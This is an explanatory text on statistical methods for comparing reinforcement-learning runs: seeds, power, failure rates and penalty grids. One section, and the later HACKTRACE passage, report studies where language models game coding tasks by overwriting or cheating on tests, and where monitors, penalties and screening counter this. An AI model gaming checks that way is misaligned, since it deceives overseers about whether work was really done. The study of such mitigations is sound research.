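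The interval for the difference between Methods A and B runs from −17 to 13. It includes zero, but this does not show that the means are equal, because the data are also compatible with Method A being much worse or much better. To claim equivalence, the researcher must first state the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the interval lies within that margin. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, uses a 90% interval. For Methods A and B, that interval is −14.5 to 10.5, which extends well beyond a margin of 5 points either way, so the test does not support equivalence.

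Equal means would not make the methods equivalent. If Method A's true success rate were 62.5%, its true mean would be 60, the same as Method B's, but more than a third of its runs would fail.

### Which question each test answers

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the two means are equal". The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The table shows five tests comparing Methods A and B, with two pass marks for the last one.

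| Test | Null hypothesis | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | The means are equal | 0.79 |
| Permutation test on the means | Scores from both methods have the same distribution | about 0.8 |
| Mann–Whitney | Scores from both methods have the same distribution | 0.18 |
| Brunner–Munzel | Each method is equally likely to win a random pair | 0.28 |
| Fisher's exact test, pass mark 40 | Runs are equally likely to reach 40 | 0.0001, favouring B |
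| Fisher's exact test, pass mark 80 | Runs are equally likely to reach 80 | 0.0000002, favouring A |

Fisher's exact test compares two counts, such as 18 successes in 30 runs against none in 30. It holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how likely such an uneven division would be if the method made no difference. For Methods A and B, it gives strong evidence that Method B is better at reaching a pass mark of 40 and that Method A is better at reaching 80. Both results are correct, but a researcher who chose the pass mark after seeing the scores could use the test to argue that either method is better.

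In a permutation test, a computer shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the 60 scores many times and counts how often the difference between the two groups is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is about 0.8 if the researcher compares means, but tiny if they compare standard deviations, because almost no shuffle will match the real gap between 39.9 and 6. The two methods clearly behave differently, even though the experiment doesn't show a reliable difference between their means.

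The Mann–Whitney and Brunner–Munzel tests both use Method A's probability of beating Method B (the probability of improvement), which is 60% here, but they calculate its uncertainty differently. The Mann–Whitney test assumes that the two methods have identical distributions under the null hypothesis. The Brunner–Munzel test allows the distributions to differ in shape and spread and estimates the uncertainty from the data, which gives a 95% interval of 41% to 79%.

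The choice of test matters for split results. Suppose Method A's true success rate were exactly 50%, so that each method won half of all pairs. With 30 runs each, the Mann–Whitney test would wrongly find a significant difference at the 5% level in about 10% of experiments, and the Brunner–Munzel test would in about 4%.

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated scores for pairs of methods with equal means or medians and counted false positives. When both distributions had two peaks and one had twice the spread of the other, the Mann–Whitney test gave more than 10% false positives at every sample size. Welch's test was the most reliable overall. Its false-positive rate was slightly too high when a distribution had two peaks and there were fewer than ten runs, and it was about 10% in some cases with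 skewed scores. They recommend Welch's test with a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01.

Some of the Mann–Whitney false positives count as false only because the methods were judged by their medians. When Colas and colleagues compared a symmetric distribution with a skewed one that had the same median, the test detected a difference more often as they added runs. But when one run is drawn at random from each of two methods with equal medians, one method can still be more likely to win, and the test correctly identified which one that was.

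Colas and colleagues also advise against the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, because it can't show which algorithm is better. It would still easily detect that Methods A and B differ, which is useful to someone who has just read that they are equivalent.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* goes further and advises against significance tests. It argues that people misread a non-significant result as proof of no effect, and that with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. It recommends reporting the size of the difference with an interval instead. For Methods A and B, "−2, with an interval of −17 to 13" is more informative than "p = 0.79", but a researcher still has to decide which difference to report.

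### When shared seeds reduce noise

Researchers can run both methods with the same seeds and analyse the difference within each pair of runs. If ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores on the same seed, the variance of the mean difference over n seeds is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n.

If the two methods' scores are positively correlated across shared seeds, the difference between them is less noisy, because a seed that raises one score tends to raise the other. If both methods have the same spread and the correlation ρ is 0.9, the variance of the difference is a tenth of what it would be with separate seeds, the same reduction that ten times as many runs would give. If ρ is negative, sharing seeds makes the comparison noisier.

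The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends paired comparisons and gives five example scores for each of two algorithms. The second algorithm is better on every seed, by 0.01 to 0.03. A paired t interval for the improvement is 0.012 to 0.032. A Welch interval for the same ten scores, which ignores the pairing, is −0.008 to 0.052 and includes zero.

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained a government to set tax policy in a simulated economy, with and without the option of paying a universal basic income. Both versions used the same 22 seeds. The correlation between their results on the same seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's goal and the outcome measured. In one comparison, basic income reduced a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018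 without it.

The likely explanation is that training settled into one of a few distinct tax regimes, depending largely on the seed. Adding basic income usually changed the policy slightly within the same regime, so comparing runs with the same seed removed most of the variation between regimes.

Pairing would help much less with Methods A and B. Most of the noise comes from Method A's split, and Method B has no matching split to cancel it. Even with perfect correlation, the standard error of the difference would fall only from 7.4 to 6.2.

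For pairing to help, the seed also has to control the same things for both algorithms. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) used each of 50 seeds to divide the data into training and test sets, so both algorithms faced the same division and a paired test was clearly appropriate. A reinforcement-learning seed that fixes the maze layout works similarly. But if two networks have different sizes, the same seed will give them unrelated initial weights, and two agents that start out alike will collect different data as soon as their behaviour diverges. Colas and colleagues' 2019 guide treats runs of different algorithms as unpaired, which is reasonable when the seed fixes little that the algorithms share but discards useful information when it fixes the maze.

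Researchers can measure the correlation once they have the runs. Sharma notes that a paired analysis is valid whatever the correlation, and describes it as no less efficient than an unpaired one when the correlation is zero. This is nearly true with 30 seeds. With three, the t multiplier is about 4.3 for a paired analysis and 2.8 for an unpaired one, so pairing narrows the confidence interval only if the correlation is substantial.

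The sign-flip test is a permutation test for paired runs. If the two methods are interchangeable, each seed's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A computer flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. The test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, which is doubtful here because Method A is about 30 points better than Method B on 18 seeds and about 50 points worse on 12.

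Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, used this sign-flip test with three seeds to evaluate small improvements to image and text classifiers. For one change that raised a text classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point on average, an unpaired Welch test gave p = 0.003, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24. Three differences have only eight possible sign patterns, and two of them, all positive and all negative, are always at least as extreme as the data, so the p-value can't be much below 0.25. Du regards this caution as a useful safeguard against exaggerated claims, but with three seeds the test can't reach significance whatever the data, so its result gives no information about whether the improvement is real. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six seeds.

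McNemar's test, the paired counterpart of Fisher's test, uses only the seeds on which one method succeeds and the other fails. Suppose Method A succeeds in 18 of 30 runs and a modified version succeeds in 24. Fisher's test gives p = 0.16. If both versions use the same seeds, and the modified version succeeds on all 18 seeds where the original succeeded plus six more, McNemar's test gives p = 0.03. But if it succeeds on ten seeds where the original failed and fails on four where the original succeeded, which is about what we would expect if the outcomes were unrelated, p is 0.18. Sharing seeds helps here only if the same seeds tend to fail under both versions.

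### A benchmark of interventions against reward hacking

The conclusions from the benchmark in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* depend on both the choice of target quantity and the variation between seeds. The paper trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on tasks with a loophole. In one task, the model is meant to solve programming problems but can also earn the reward by overwriting the tests that check its code.

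The first version of the benchmark had only the programming task and used three runs per condition. Without any intervention, the model learned to exploit the loophole in every run, and after training it did so on about 79% of test problems. The two main interventions relied on a monitor to flag suspicious answers. A penalty lowered the reward for a flagged answer, while screening removed the answer so that the model did not learn from it. The researchers combined each intervention with five monitors. One was always right, and two were versions of it with accuracy lowered to 90% and 70%. This gave 15 runs with penalties and 15 with screening.

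Most runs either avoided the loophole almost completely or exploited it on 40–60% of test problems. With a penalty and the 90%-accurate monitor, the average exploitation rate was 15%, but only one of the three runs had learned to hack. The individual rates must have been roughly 0%, 0% and 45%, so no run was close to the average.

Penalties did somewhat better than screening at preventing hacking. One of the 15 penalty runs ended with a hacking rate above 20%, compared with four of the 15 screening runs, but this is weak evidence (Fisher's test gives p = 0.33). Screening did better on programming skill, with the screened models solving 2.3 percentage points more of the problems after adjustment for the monitor's accuracy (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). The choice between the methods might therefore depend on whether someone cares more about preventing hacking or about programming skill.

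Many of the benchmark's other significance tests averaged the three runs and then compared results across the test problems, so they apply only to these trained models.

In the follow-up, Wong and colleagues trained ten runs per condition and judged interventions on the programming task mainly by the share of runs that hacked. They now recommend screening over penalties when the monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They found no benefit from screening when the monitor was another language model.

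They also found that easier programming problems made hacking less common. Without a monitor, six of ten runs hacked on the easy problems, compared with all ten on the hard ones. Although that is a gap of 40 percentage points, Fisher's test gives p = 0.09. The difference was clearer in the time until hacking took hold, which was about 70 training steps longer on the easy problems (p < 0.001).

Experiments with three seeds remain common. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared seven training conditions on three seeds each. One type of penalty held hacking near zero on two seeds and failed on the third, while a variant of that penalty eventually failed on all three. The difference between two successes in three and none in three has a p-value of 0.4, so these runs can't establish which version is better.

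### What 30 split runs can establish

Thirty runs of Method A show that the same configuration can succeed or fail, and that it probably fails between 25% and 58% of the time. They can't show whether Method A is better than Method B until someone chooses which quantity to compare. They also can't show why some runs succeed and others fail.

Comparing the 12 failed runs with the 18 successful ones may not reveal why some failed. If a researcher compares them on 20 unrelated features, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ significantly by luck. A real difference may also be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. Failed agents might have explored less because they had already settled on a poor policy, in which case encouraging exploration later in training would not necessarily help.

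A better approach is to change one suspected cause and train again. When Metoyer switched off one PPO option, the number of runs that farmed rewards fell from nine in 20 to none (Fisher's test, p = 0.001). Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the option contributed to the failures.

A researcher who suspects that the random start causes the failures can use separate seeds for the initial weights and the environment. With six seeds for each, for example, training every combination takes 36 runs. If most failures occur with the same few sets of initial weights, whatever the environment seed, the weights are probably responsible.

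## How many runs a claim needs

The number of training runs an experiment needs depends on what the researcher wants to claim. One failed run is enough to show that a method can fail. Showing that it fails less than 5% of the time takes about 60 runs without a failure, and telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes several hundred runs per method.

### Groups that a small sample misses

If Method A's true success rate is 60%, 28% of three-run experiments would show no split, because all three runs would succeed or all three would fail. That share falls to 9% with five runs and 0.6% with ten.

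Rare failures are much easier to miss. If a share f of runs fails, the chance that n runs include no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ.

| True failure rate | No failure in 3 runs | No failure in 10 runs | No failure in 30 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 0.6% | almost never | 6 |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% | 59 |
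| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when every run has succeeded. The limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If no run fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% for 30 runs, 26% for ten and 63% for three. A quick approximation is 3/n, where n is the number of runs. These limits are one-sided because the question is only how high the failure rate could be. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises the upper limit for 30 runs without a failure to 11.6%.

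*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, uses an exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for a count of successes. With no successes in eight runs, the true success rate could be as high as 36.9%. This limit is calculated from the eight runs, even though each model answered 200 evaluation questions.

A narrow confidence interval for the mean also doesn't show that there were enough runs to detect rare failures. In *CRAX*, the intervals narrowed only slowly after five seeds on most tasks, so the paper describes the benefit of further seeds as small. That is reasonable for estimating the mean on those tasks, but if 5% of runs fail, a set of five runs will contain no failures 77% of the time.

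### Intervals from samples with no failures

When a sample misses a group of runs, the confidence interval is also distorted, because its width depends on the spread of the sampled runs. Patterson and colleagues showed this with ten DQN runs on PuddleWorld, the navigation task where about 5% of runs do very badly. All ten runs happened to do well, so their average was too high and their spread too small. Four of the intervals the researchers drew missed the true mean, which they had estimated from 250 runs.

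One interval, the Bernstein, did contain the true mean, but it is very wide because it assumes very little about how the scores are distributed. Using it to tell DQN apart from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task, and 30 for an accurate mean. Treating those numbers as a general rule would be risky, because if 5% of runs fail, a set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no failures.

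Suppose each experiment has 30 runs of a method that scores 90 in 95% of runs and 10 in the rest, so its true mean is 86. In about 21% of experiments, every run scores 90, and the t interval is the single point 90, which misses the true mean. If at least one run scores 10, the interval nearly always contains 86. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean in only about 78% of experiments.

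### Planning a comparison of means

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a 5% significance threshold. For two means, the approximate number of runs per method is

n = 7.85 × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / Δ²,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores and Δ is the true difference. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the power.

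Because Δ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends 16 seeds per method to detect a 5-point gain and about 100 for a 2-point gain. These figures correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. The guide stresses that σ has to come from independently trained runs.

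Split results need far more runs. If Method A's true success rate is 60%, its standard deviation is about 39, compared with 6 for Method B. Detecting a true difference of 5 points between their means would take about 490 runs of each method, and detecting the 2-point difference in the constructed example would take about 3,100.

Running both methods equally often is inefficient here, because nearly all the noise comes from Method A. The most efficient split makes each method's number of runs proportional to its standard deviation. For a 5-point difference, about 556 runs of Method A and 85 of Method B would give the same power as 490 of each, with roughly a third fewer runs in total.

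Colas and colleagues worked through such a calculation for deep reinforcement learning in 2018. They compared two versions of DDPG, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots. One version explored by adding noise to the agent's actions, and the other by adding noise to the network's weights. In a pilot with five runs each on HalfCheetah, the means were 3,523 and 4,905, but Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that five runs had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, and that ten would reduce this to 19%. They then ran each version ten times and obtained p = 0.0037.

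Those percentages are for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The usual two-sided test would miss the difference about 68% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten.

The calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of the standard deviation, σ. Colas and colleagues showed that a five-run pilot can easily underestimate σ by 40%. In one of their examples, that error reduced the calculated number of runs from 17 to 7. They advise using at least 20 pilot runs, then training more runs than the formula gives.

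Krishnamachari suggests a smaller pilot of about ten seeds for paired comparisons, and sets Δ to the smallest improvement the researcher would care about. This choice of Δ is safer than the difference seen in the pilot, which may be large by chance. But neither pilot is reliable when failures are rare. For the method that fails 5% of the time, ten pilot runs would include no failures in 60% of cases, giving a standard deviation of zero when the true value is about 17.

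Researchers should also decide the number of runs before testing. A researcher who tests after 10, 20 and 30 runs and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will get a false positive about 11% of the time when the methods are equal. Adding runs is harmless if the aim is only to estimate a mean more precisely, but a significance test has to correct for repeated testing.

### Planning a comparison of success rates

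A success fraction has no separate standard deviation to estimate, because its variance follows from the success rate p itself: p(1 − p) per run. To compare true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs per method is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The first term assumes that the rates are equal, as the test's null hypothesis does, and the second uses the actual rates.

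| True success rates | Runs per method for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |

In the last row, an already reliable method's failure rate falls by half. Users might value that improvement highly, but detecting it dependably takes more than 400 runs per method.

In the earlier example, Method A succeeded in 18 of 30 runs and a modified version in 24 of 30. The standard two-proportion test gives p = 0.09, and Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small samples, gives p = 0.16. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −3 to 43 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both no improvement and a very large one.

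If the true success rates were 60% and 80%, 30 runs per method would give only about a 39% chance of a significant result on the two-proportion test. Significant results would also tend to exaggerate the improvement. For example, if the unmodified version succeeded in 18 of its 30 runs, the modified version would need at least 25 successes to reach p < 0.05, which is an improvement of 23 percentage points when the true improvement is 20.

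### Comparing many algorithms at once

Benchmarks need even more runs. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic tasks, enough to estimate true performance very accurately. They then drew 1,000 smaller experiments at each of several sizes and checked how often the 95% bootstrap intervals were wrong.

The intervals became reliable at between 10 and 100 runs per combination, depending on how the researchers weighted the tasks. The weighting that needed only 10 runs produced intervals too wide to tell the algorithms apart. Jordan and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't trust such intervals from fewer than 100 runs per combination on general benchmarks, and that identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more.

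They set a strict standard by requiring the intervals for all the algorithms to be correct at the same time, so the figure of 100 does not apply directly to a comparison of two methods on one task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* found its intervals reliable with ten runs per game, but it estimated a different average and did not require several intervals to be correct at once.

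### Separating training differences from test noise

Two runs can get different scores because training produced different agents or because one agent was luckier in its tests. Reveron-Fonseca measured these two effects separately in *Memory or a Clock?*, using the small grid mazes and 30 seeds per network design mentioned earlier. An agent sees only the area in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball, with a green key as a distraction. The two designs were an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, and an MLP, a smaller network with no memory.

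After training, the LSTM agents succeeded in 84.0% of 64 test mazes and the MLP agents in 58.9%. The gap was 25.1 points, with a 95% interval of 20.8 to 29.5. Both designs used the same 30 seeds. The LSTM did better on 29 and tied on the other.

Reveron-Fonseca then replayed every saved agent three more times with its weights frozen and new random draws for its actions. These replays make it possible to split each result into parts:

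result = overall mean + seed effect + maze effect + seed-and-maze effect + test noise.

The seed effect is how much better or worse a run is on average. The maze effect accounts for some mazes being harder for every agent, and the combined effect accounts for some agents finding particular mazes easier. Test noise is the variation in results when the same agent replays the same maze.

When two designs share seeds and mazes, the maze effects common to both cancel out of the comparison. The variance of the measured gap for one seed is then

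V = σ²_seed + σ²_seed×maze / M + σ²_noise / (M × R),

where M is the number of mazes and R is the number of times each agent plays each one. The number of paired seeds needed for 80% power is 7.85 × V / δ², where δ is the true gap. The table gives the results for three ways of judging a run.

| Measure | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap | 10-point gap, three tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
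| Final success rate | 43 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Average success over training | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Whether the run learned the task (yes/no) | 369 | 93 | 24 | 46 |

The rows compare gaps of equal size, and on that basis the average over training needs the fewest seeds. But the actual gap on that measure was only 5.8 points, which would take six or seven seeds to detect, while the 25-point gap in final success would take only two or three.

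The yes/no verdict was much less stable. A run counted as having learned the task if its success rate reached 75% in two consecutive checks during training. By this rule, 26 of the 30 LSTM runs learned the task and none of the MLP runs did. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved LSTM agents, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs. He estimated that 76% of the variation in verdicts was test noise, but the estimate is imprecise and the data are compatible with no real differences between seeds.

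The reason is that many LSTM runs were close to the pass mark. Each check used only 32 mazes, so its result has noise of roughly 5 points. An agent with a true success rate near 80% can easily fall below 75% in one check and pass the next.

The verdict needs 93 seeds because of the total variance in the pass/fail results, not just the part caused by test noise. Any yes/no result with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), whatever causes it to vary. For the LSTM that is 26/30 × 4/30, or about 0.116, and the MLP adds nothing because it never passed. Putting 0.116 into the formula gives 91 seeds, close to the published 93. The share of the variance due to noise still affects what would help, because averaging several tests removes noise, but only more runs can average out real differences in training.

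Researchers reporting a success fraction should therefore first check whether any runs score near the pass mark. Method A's runs score 10 or 90, so retesting the agents would rarely change which runs pass, and only more training runs would make its success fraction more precise. Reporting the mean score instead would not help, because each score depends only on whether the run succeeded. When scores cluster around the pass mark, the score is far more informative than whether the run passed, as the drop from 93 seeds to 11 illustrates.

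Thirty seeds showed that the LSTM did better, but not why. In a second set of experiments, Reveron-Fonseca gave memory-free networks the current step number. On 64 new mazes, the LSTM succeeded in 95.0% of episodes. A memory-free network of the same size succeeded in 91.7% with the step number and 65.1% without it. The reward falls as time passes and episodes stop after 32 steps, so much of the LSTM's apparent advantage in memory came from being able to keep time. Training more runs of the original two designs would have given a more precise estimate of the gap, but would not have shown that timekeeping explained much of it.

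### When more tests or more mazes help

Extra tests are worth running when test noise makes up much of V and testing takes little time compared with training. For final success, test noise accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the gap, so even perfect testing could reduce the number of seeds by only about a quarter. Three tests per run reduced it from 43 to 36 for a 5-point gap. For the yes/no verdict, three tests per run halved the number of seeds. The extra testing was well worth the time in these experiments, because a training run took about five or six minutes and replaying all its saved agents three times took about one.

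A claim about mazes outside the test set requires more mazes. Maze difficulty then no longer cancels out and adds σ²_maze / M to the variance of the mean, however many agents the researcher trains. For the MLP, the 64 mazes alone contribute a margin of error of about 7 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take at least 140 mazes, even with unlimited runs. For the gap between the designs, the same precision would take 178 seeds on new mazes, compared with 21 on the fixed set.

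Rare events within an agent's behaviour also require more testing. Krishnamachari gives the example of the 99th percentile of delays in a computer network. If each run is too short to record many extreme delays, the estimate is unstable even when the run is repeated many times. Similarly, a controller that crashes in one episode in 1,000 needs thousands of test episodes, while a training method that produces a useless controller one time in 20 needs dozens of training runs.

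### When a second batch disagrees with the first

Even 32 runs can give a mean that a larger batch does not confirm. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) studies bandit problems in which the agent learns the result of a choice only later, or never. In one test with 64 options, seeds 0 to 31 gave a mean regret of 19,672 with a standard error of 57. Another 256 seeds gave 19,822 with a standard error of 18.

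The difference of 150 is about 2.5 standard errors (p = 0.012), and the second mean would fall outside a 95% t interval from the first batch. Han reran the original 32 seeds and reproduced every result exactly, which ruled out one possible cause. Chance is a plausible explanation, since it would produce a gap this large in about one in 80 such checks.

The disagreement is only 0.76% of the mean, while another algorithm in the same test had a regret more than 12,000 higher. It would matter only in a comparison with a method whose regret was within a few hundred of this one's. Han takes the larger batch as the better estimate and keeps the first for comparisons with other algorithms that used the same seeds. This avoids the tempting mistake of reporting whichever batch looks better.

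### Models too costly to train 30 times

Training a large model even ten times may be impractical. Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) show in *Below the Noise Floor* what three to six runs can reveal. They used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns partly by imitating a larger "teacher". The student had 1.5 billion parameters and had to read a request and choose the right software function from two to four candidates. This is not reinforcement learning, but the problem of few seeds is the same.

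Six runs without distillation averaged 82.6% accuracy. Five runs of standard distillation scored 82.0%, 81.1%, 62.2%, 48.7% and 31.5%. Another version used the teacher's guidance only on examples where the teacher was correct, and its three runs scored 86.5%, 83.8% and 0.9%.

These results are strong evidence that distillation can fail badly in this setup. One failed run is enough to support that claim, provided a fault in the experiment did not cause it. Sumit and colleagues strengthened the evidence by reading the outputs. In the run that scored 0.9%, the model usually wrote out its reasoning but stopped before naming a function. In the worst run of standard distillation, the model named valid functions but confused related ones.

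The failure rates are much less certain. One failure in three runs gives a 95% Wilson interval of 6% to 79% for the failure rate. The researchers also describe the results as bimodal, but the five scores for standard distillation are spread fairly evenly between 31.5% and 82.0%, and five runs are too few to distinguish two groups from one very wide one.

Claims that a method is stable have even weaker support. Two other versions, which delayed or weakened the teacher's influence, had no failures in four runs each, but that is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% for each. Comparing none in four with two in five for standard distillation gives p = 0.44 on Fisher's test. Even pooling the two apparently stable methods and comparing them with the three that had failures gives p = 0.13, and that figure is too low because the groups were chosen after seeing the results.

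Sumit and colleagues make a similar point about a version that did not fail in any of its four runs. They estimate a 30–50% chance of this result even if the version is as likely to fail as the others. The failure rates they quote, between one in five and one in three, imply a chance of 20–41%, but their conclusion still holds.

A few runs also cannot reliably detect small gains. With the baseline's standard deviation of 4.8 points, detecting a 3-point improvement would take about 41 runs per method. Sumit and colleagues first saw a 3.8-point gain from adding function descriptions to the prompt, but they had run each version only once, with different sets of examples. When they used the same examples and three shared seeds, the changes were +0.9, −8.1 and −0.9 points. The mean change was −2.7 points, with a 95% t interval from about −15 to 9, and they rightly make no claim in either direction.

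They treat their three-run results as evidence that a kind of failure exists, and advise against using them to rank methods. Large effects can still be clear from a few runs if the spread is small. In the maze experiments, for example, three paired seeds would have been enough to detect a 20-point gap in final success. But the researcher would need earlier evidence about the spread, because three runs cannot estimate it reliably.

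It also helps to check whether more runs are feasible. Each distillation run took 35 to 50 minutes on one graphics card, so 30 runs of each of the eight methods would have taken 140 to 200 hours. The researchers did their experiments within four days, but a few more days with the same equipment would have given much better estimates of the failure rates. Another option is to use the runs on two or three methods instead of eight.

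When only one full run is possible, Jordan and colleagues recommend studying what happens during training. They suggest saving the agent partway through, changing one part of the algorithm, such as how it explores, and training for a short time. The researcher then measures the result, restores the saved agent and tries another version. This takes far less computation than repeating the full run, and it can show how a change affects learning from that point. Repeating the short stretches with new seeds would make the comparison more precise, but every stretch starts from the same agent, so the result may not hold for an agent from another run.

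## How to read a grid of penalty weights

A sensitivity grid lists results for several values of one setting while everything else stays fixed. Most settings, such as the size of each learning step, affect how well an agent learns a task. The penalty weight λ also affects which task it learns, so a high score in one cell may not mean the same thing as a high score in another.

### Why penalised returns are not comparable

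Suppose a delivery robot can learn one of two habits. Driving fast earns 100 a day with 10 collisions, and driving slowly earns 40 with none. If each collision is penalised by λ, then at λ = 2 the best choice is to drive fast, for a penalised return of 80. At λ = 8, driving fast would return 20, so the best choice is to drive slowly, for a return of 40. An agent that learns to drive slowly at λ = 8 therefore has a lower return than one that learns to drive fast at λ = 2, even though each has learned the best habit for its own penalty weight.

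A higher λ lowers the penalised return of any agent that still has collisions, even if its behaviour stays the same. For agents that learn perfectly, the highest penalised return in a grid is always at the smallest λ, so choosing λ by penalised return means choosing the weakest penalty.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) that tuning the penalty weight λ is unlike tuning a setting such as step size, because a badly chosen λ means solving the wrong problem, not just solving the right one poorly. They add that a weight has no meaning by itself, because the reward and the penalty usually have different units. For a non-negotiable requirement, such as at most two collisions a day, they recommend building the limit into the training problem. They accept that a penalty may be more natural for behaviour that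 a designer merely wants to discourage.

A weight can also be too small to change which behaviour earns the most reward. *HACKTRACE* (2026) trained code-writing models with two kinds of penalty for cheating on tests. With weights of 1 or less, an answer that passed by cheating still received a reward of 0.56 under one penalty and 0.66 under the other, while a failed attempt received about −0.08. Cheating therefore remained the best available action on problems where no honest solution could pass the visible tests. A grid that stopped at λ = 1 could have led readers to conclude that penalties do not work, when the weights were just too small to make honesty the better-rewarded choice.

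### Plotting the trade-off

Every cell of the grid needs the same two unpenalised measures: how well the agent does the task and how often it does what the penalty is meant to discourage. Either measure can mislead when reported alone, since a model that never cheats may also have stopped solving problems. *HACKTRACE* reports both at λ = 10, over eight pairs of runs. With its own penalty, the rates were 0.3% for cheating and 26.0% for honest passes, compared with 1.2% and 23.6% for a penalty based on the model's self-reports. The interval for the difference excluded zero for cheating but not for honest passes.

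The usual plot has one point for each λ, with the unwanted behaviour on the horizontal axis and task performance on the vertical one. A point is on the Pareto frontier if no other point has both better performance and less of the unwanted behaviour. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) drew such frontiers for eight simulated robot tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds per weight, and averaged the return and the safety cost over the last 5% of training.

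The slope of a frontier shows how much return the agent must give up to reduce the cost. On a task where a robot moves in circles, reducing the cost below about 20 lowered the return sharply, while allowing a higher cost added little return. On a one-legged hopping task, the frontier was steep at costs below about 25, flatter up to about 300 and steep again after that. A claim that safety on a task requires little loss of return may therefore be true only at some cost limits.

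Spoor and colleagues also plotted return and cost separately against λ. To find a weight for a given cost limit, a reader can draw a horizontal line at that limit and read off the λ where the cost curve crosses it. This λ was different on each task, so a weight that works on one task is a poor guide to another.

A point whose mean cost meets the limit can still include runs that exceed it. For a cost limit of 400 on the running task HalfCheetah, the selected fixed weight gave a mean cost of 283.8 with a standard deviation of 427.6 over ten seeds. Costs cannot be negative, and numbers between 0 and M with mean μ have a variance of at most μ(M − μ), so at least one run must have had a cost above 860, more than twice the limit. Spoor and colleagues warn of this problem and ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. The simplest way to show such runs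 when plotting a grid is to add a small dot for every run, coloured by its λ, behind the point for the mean.

### What rescaling the reward does to λ

λ only has meaning relative to the size of the reward. If the delivery robot earns 100 for a parcel instead of 10, a weight of 50 has the same effect as 5 did before. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) states the general rule that multiplying all rewards by ρ leaves the best policy unchanged only if λ is also multiplied by ρ.

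Many programs rescale rewards automatically, and the effect of a penalty weight depends on whether they do so before or after subtracting the penalty. Suppose a program divides the task reward by 20 and then subtracts λ × collisions. A weight of 1 then has the same effect as a weight of 20 in the original units. If the program subtracts the penalty first and divides the total by 20, the balance between reward and penalty stays the same. Two papers can therefore both report λ = 1 even though their agents were trained on very different objectives.

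Large weights cause a separate problem because they make the whole training signal larger. An agent may then do badly because its updates are too big, even if the objective itself is sensible. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by dividing the objective by 1 + λ:

(task return − λ × cost) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by a constant does not change which policy is best, but it limits the size of the updates. It also shows how the training signal is split between the return and the cost. At λ = 1, each has half the weight. At λ = 9, the return has 10%, and at λ = 99, it has 1%.

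They also tested a correction for the scale of the reward. At each update, the correction measures how strongly the reward and the cost each push on the network, and rescales the cost so that the two pushes are equal at λ = 1. They trained on a navigation task with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, using a method that adjusts λ during training. The learning curves for the three versions were nearly identical with the correction but differed greatly without it.

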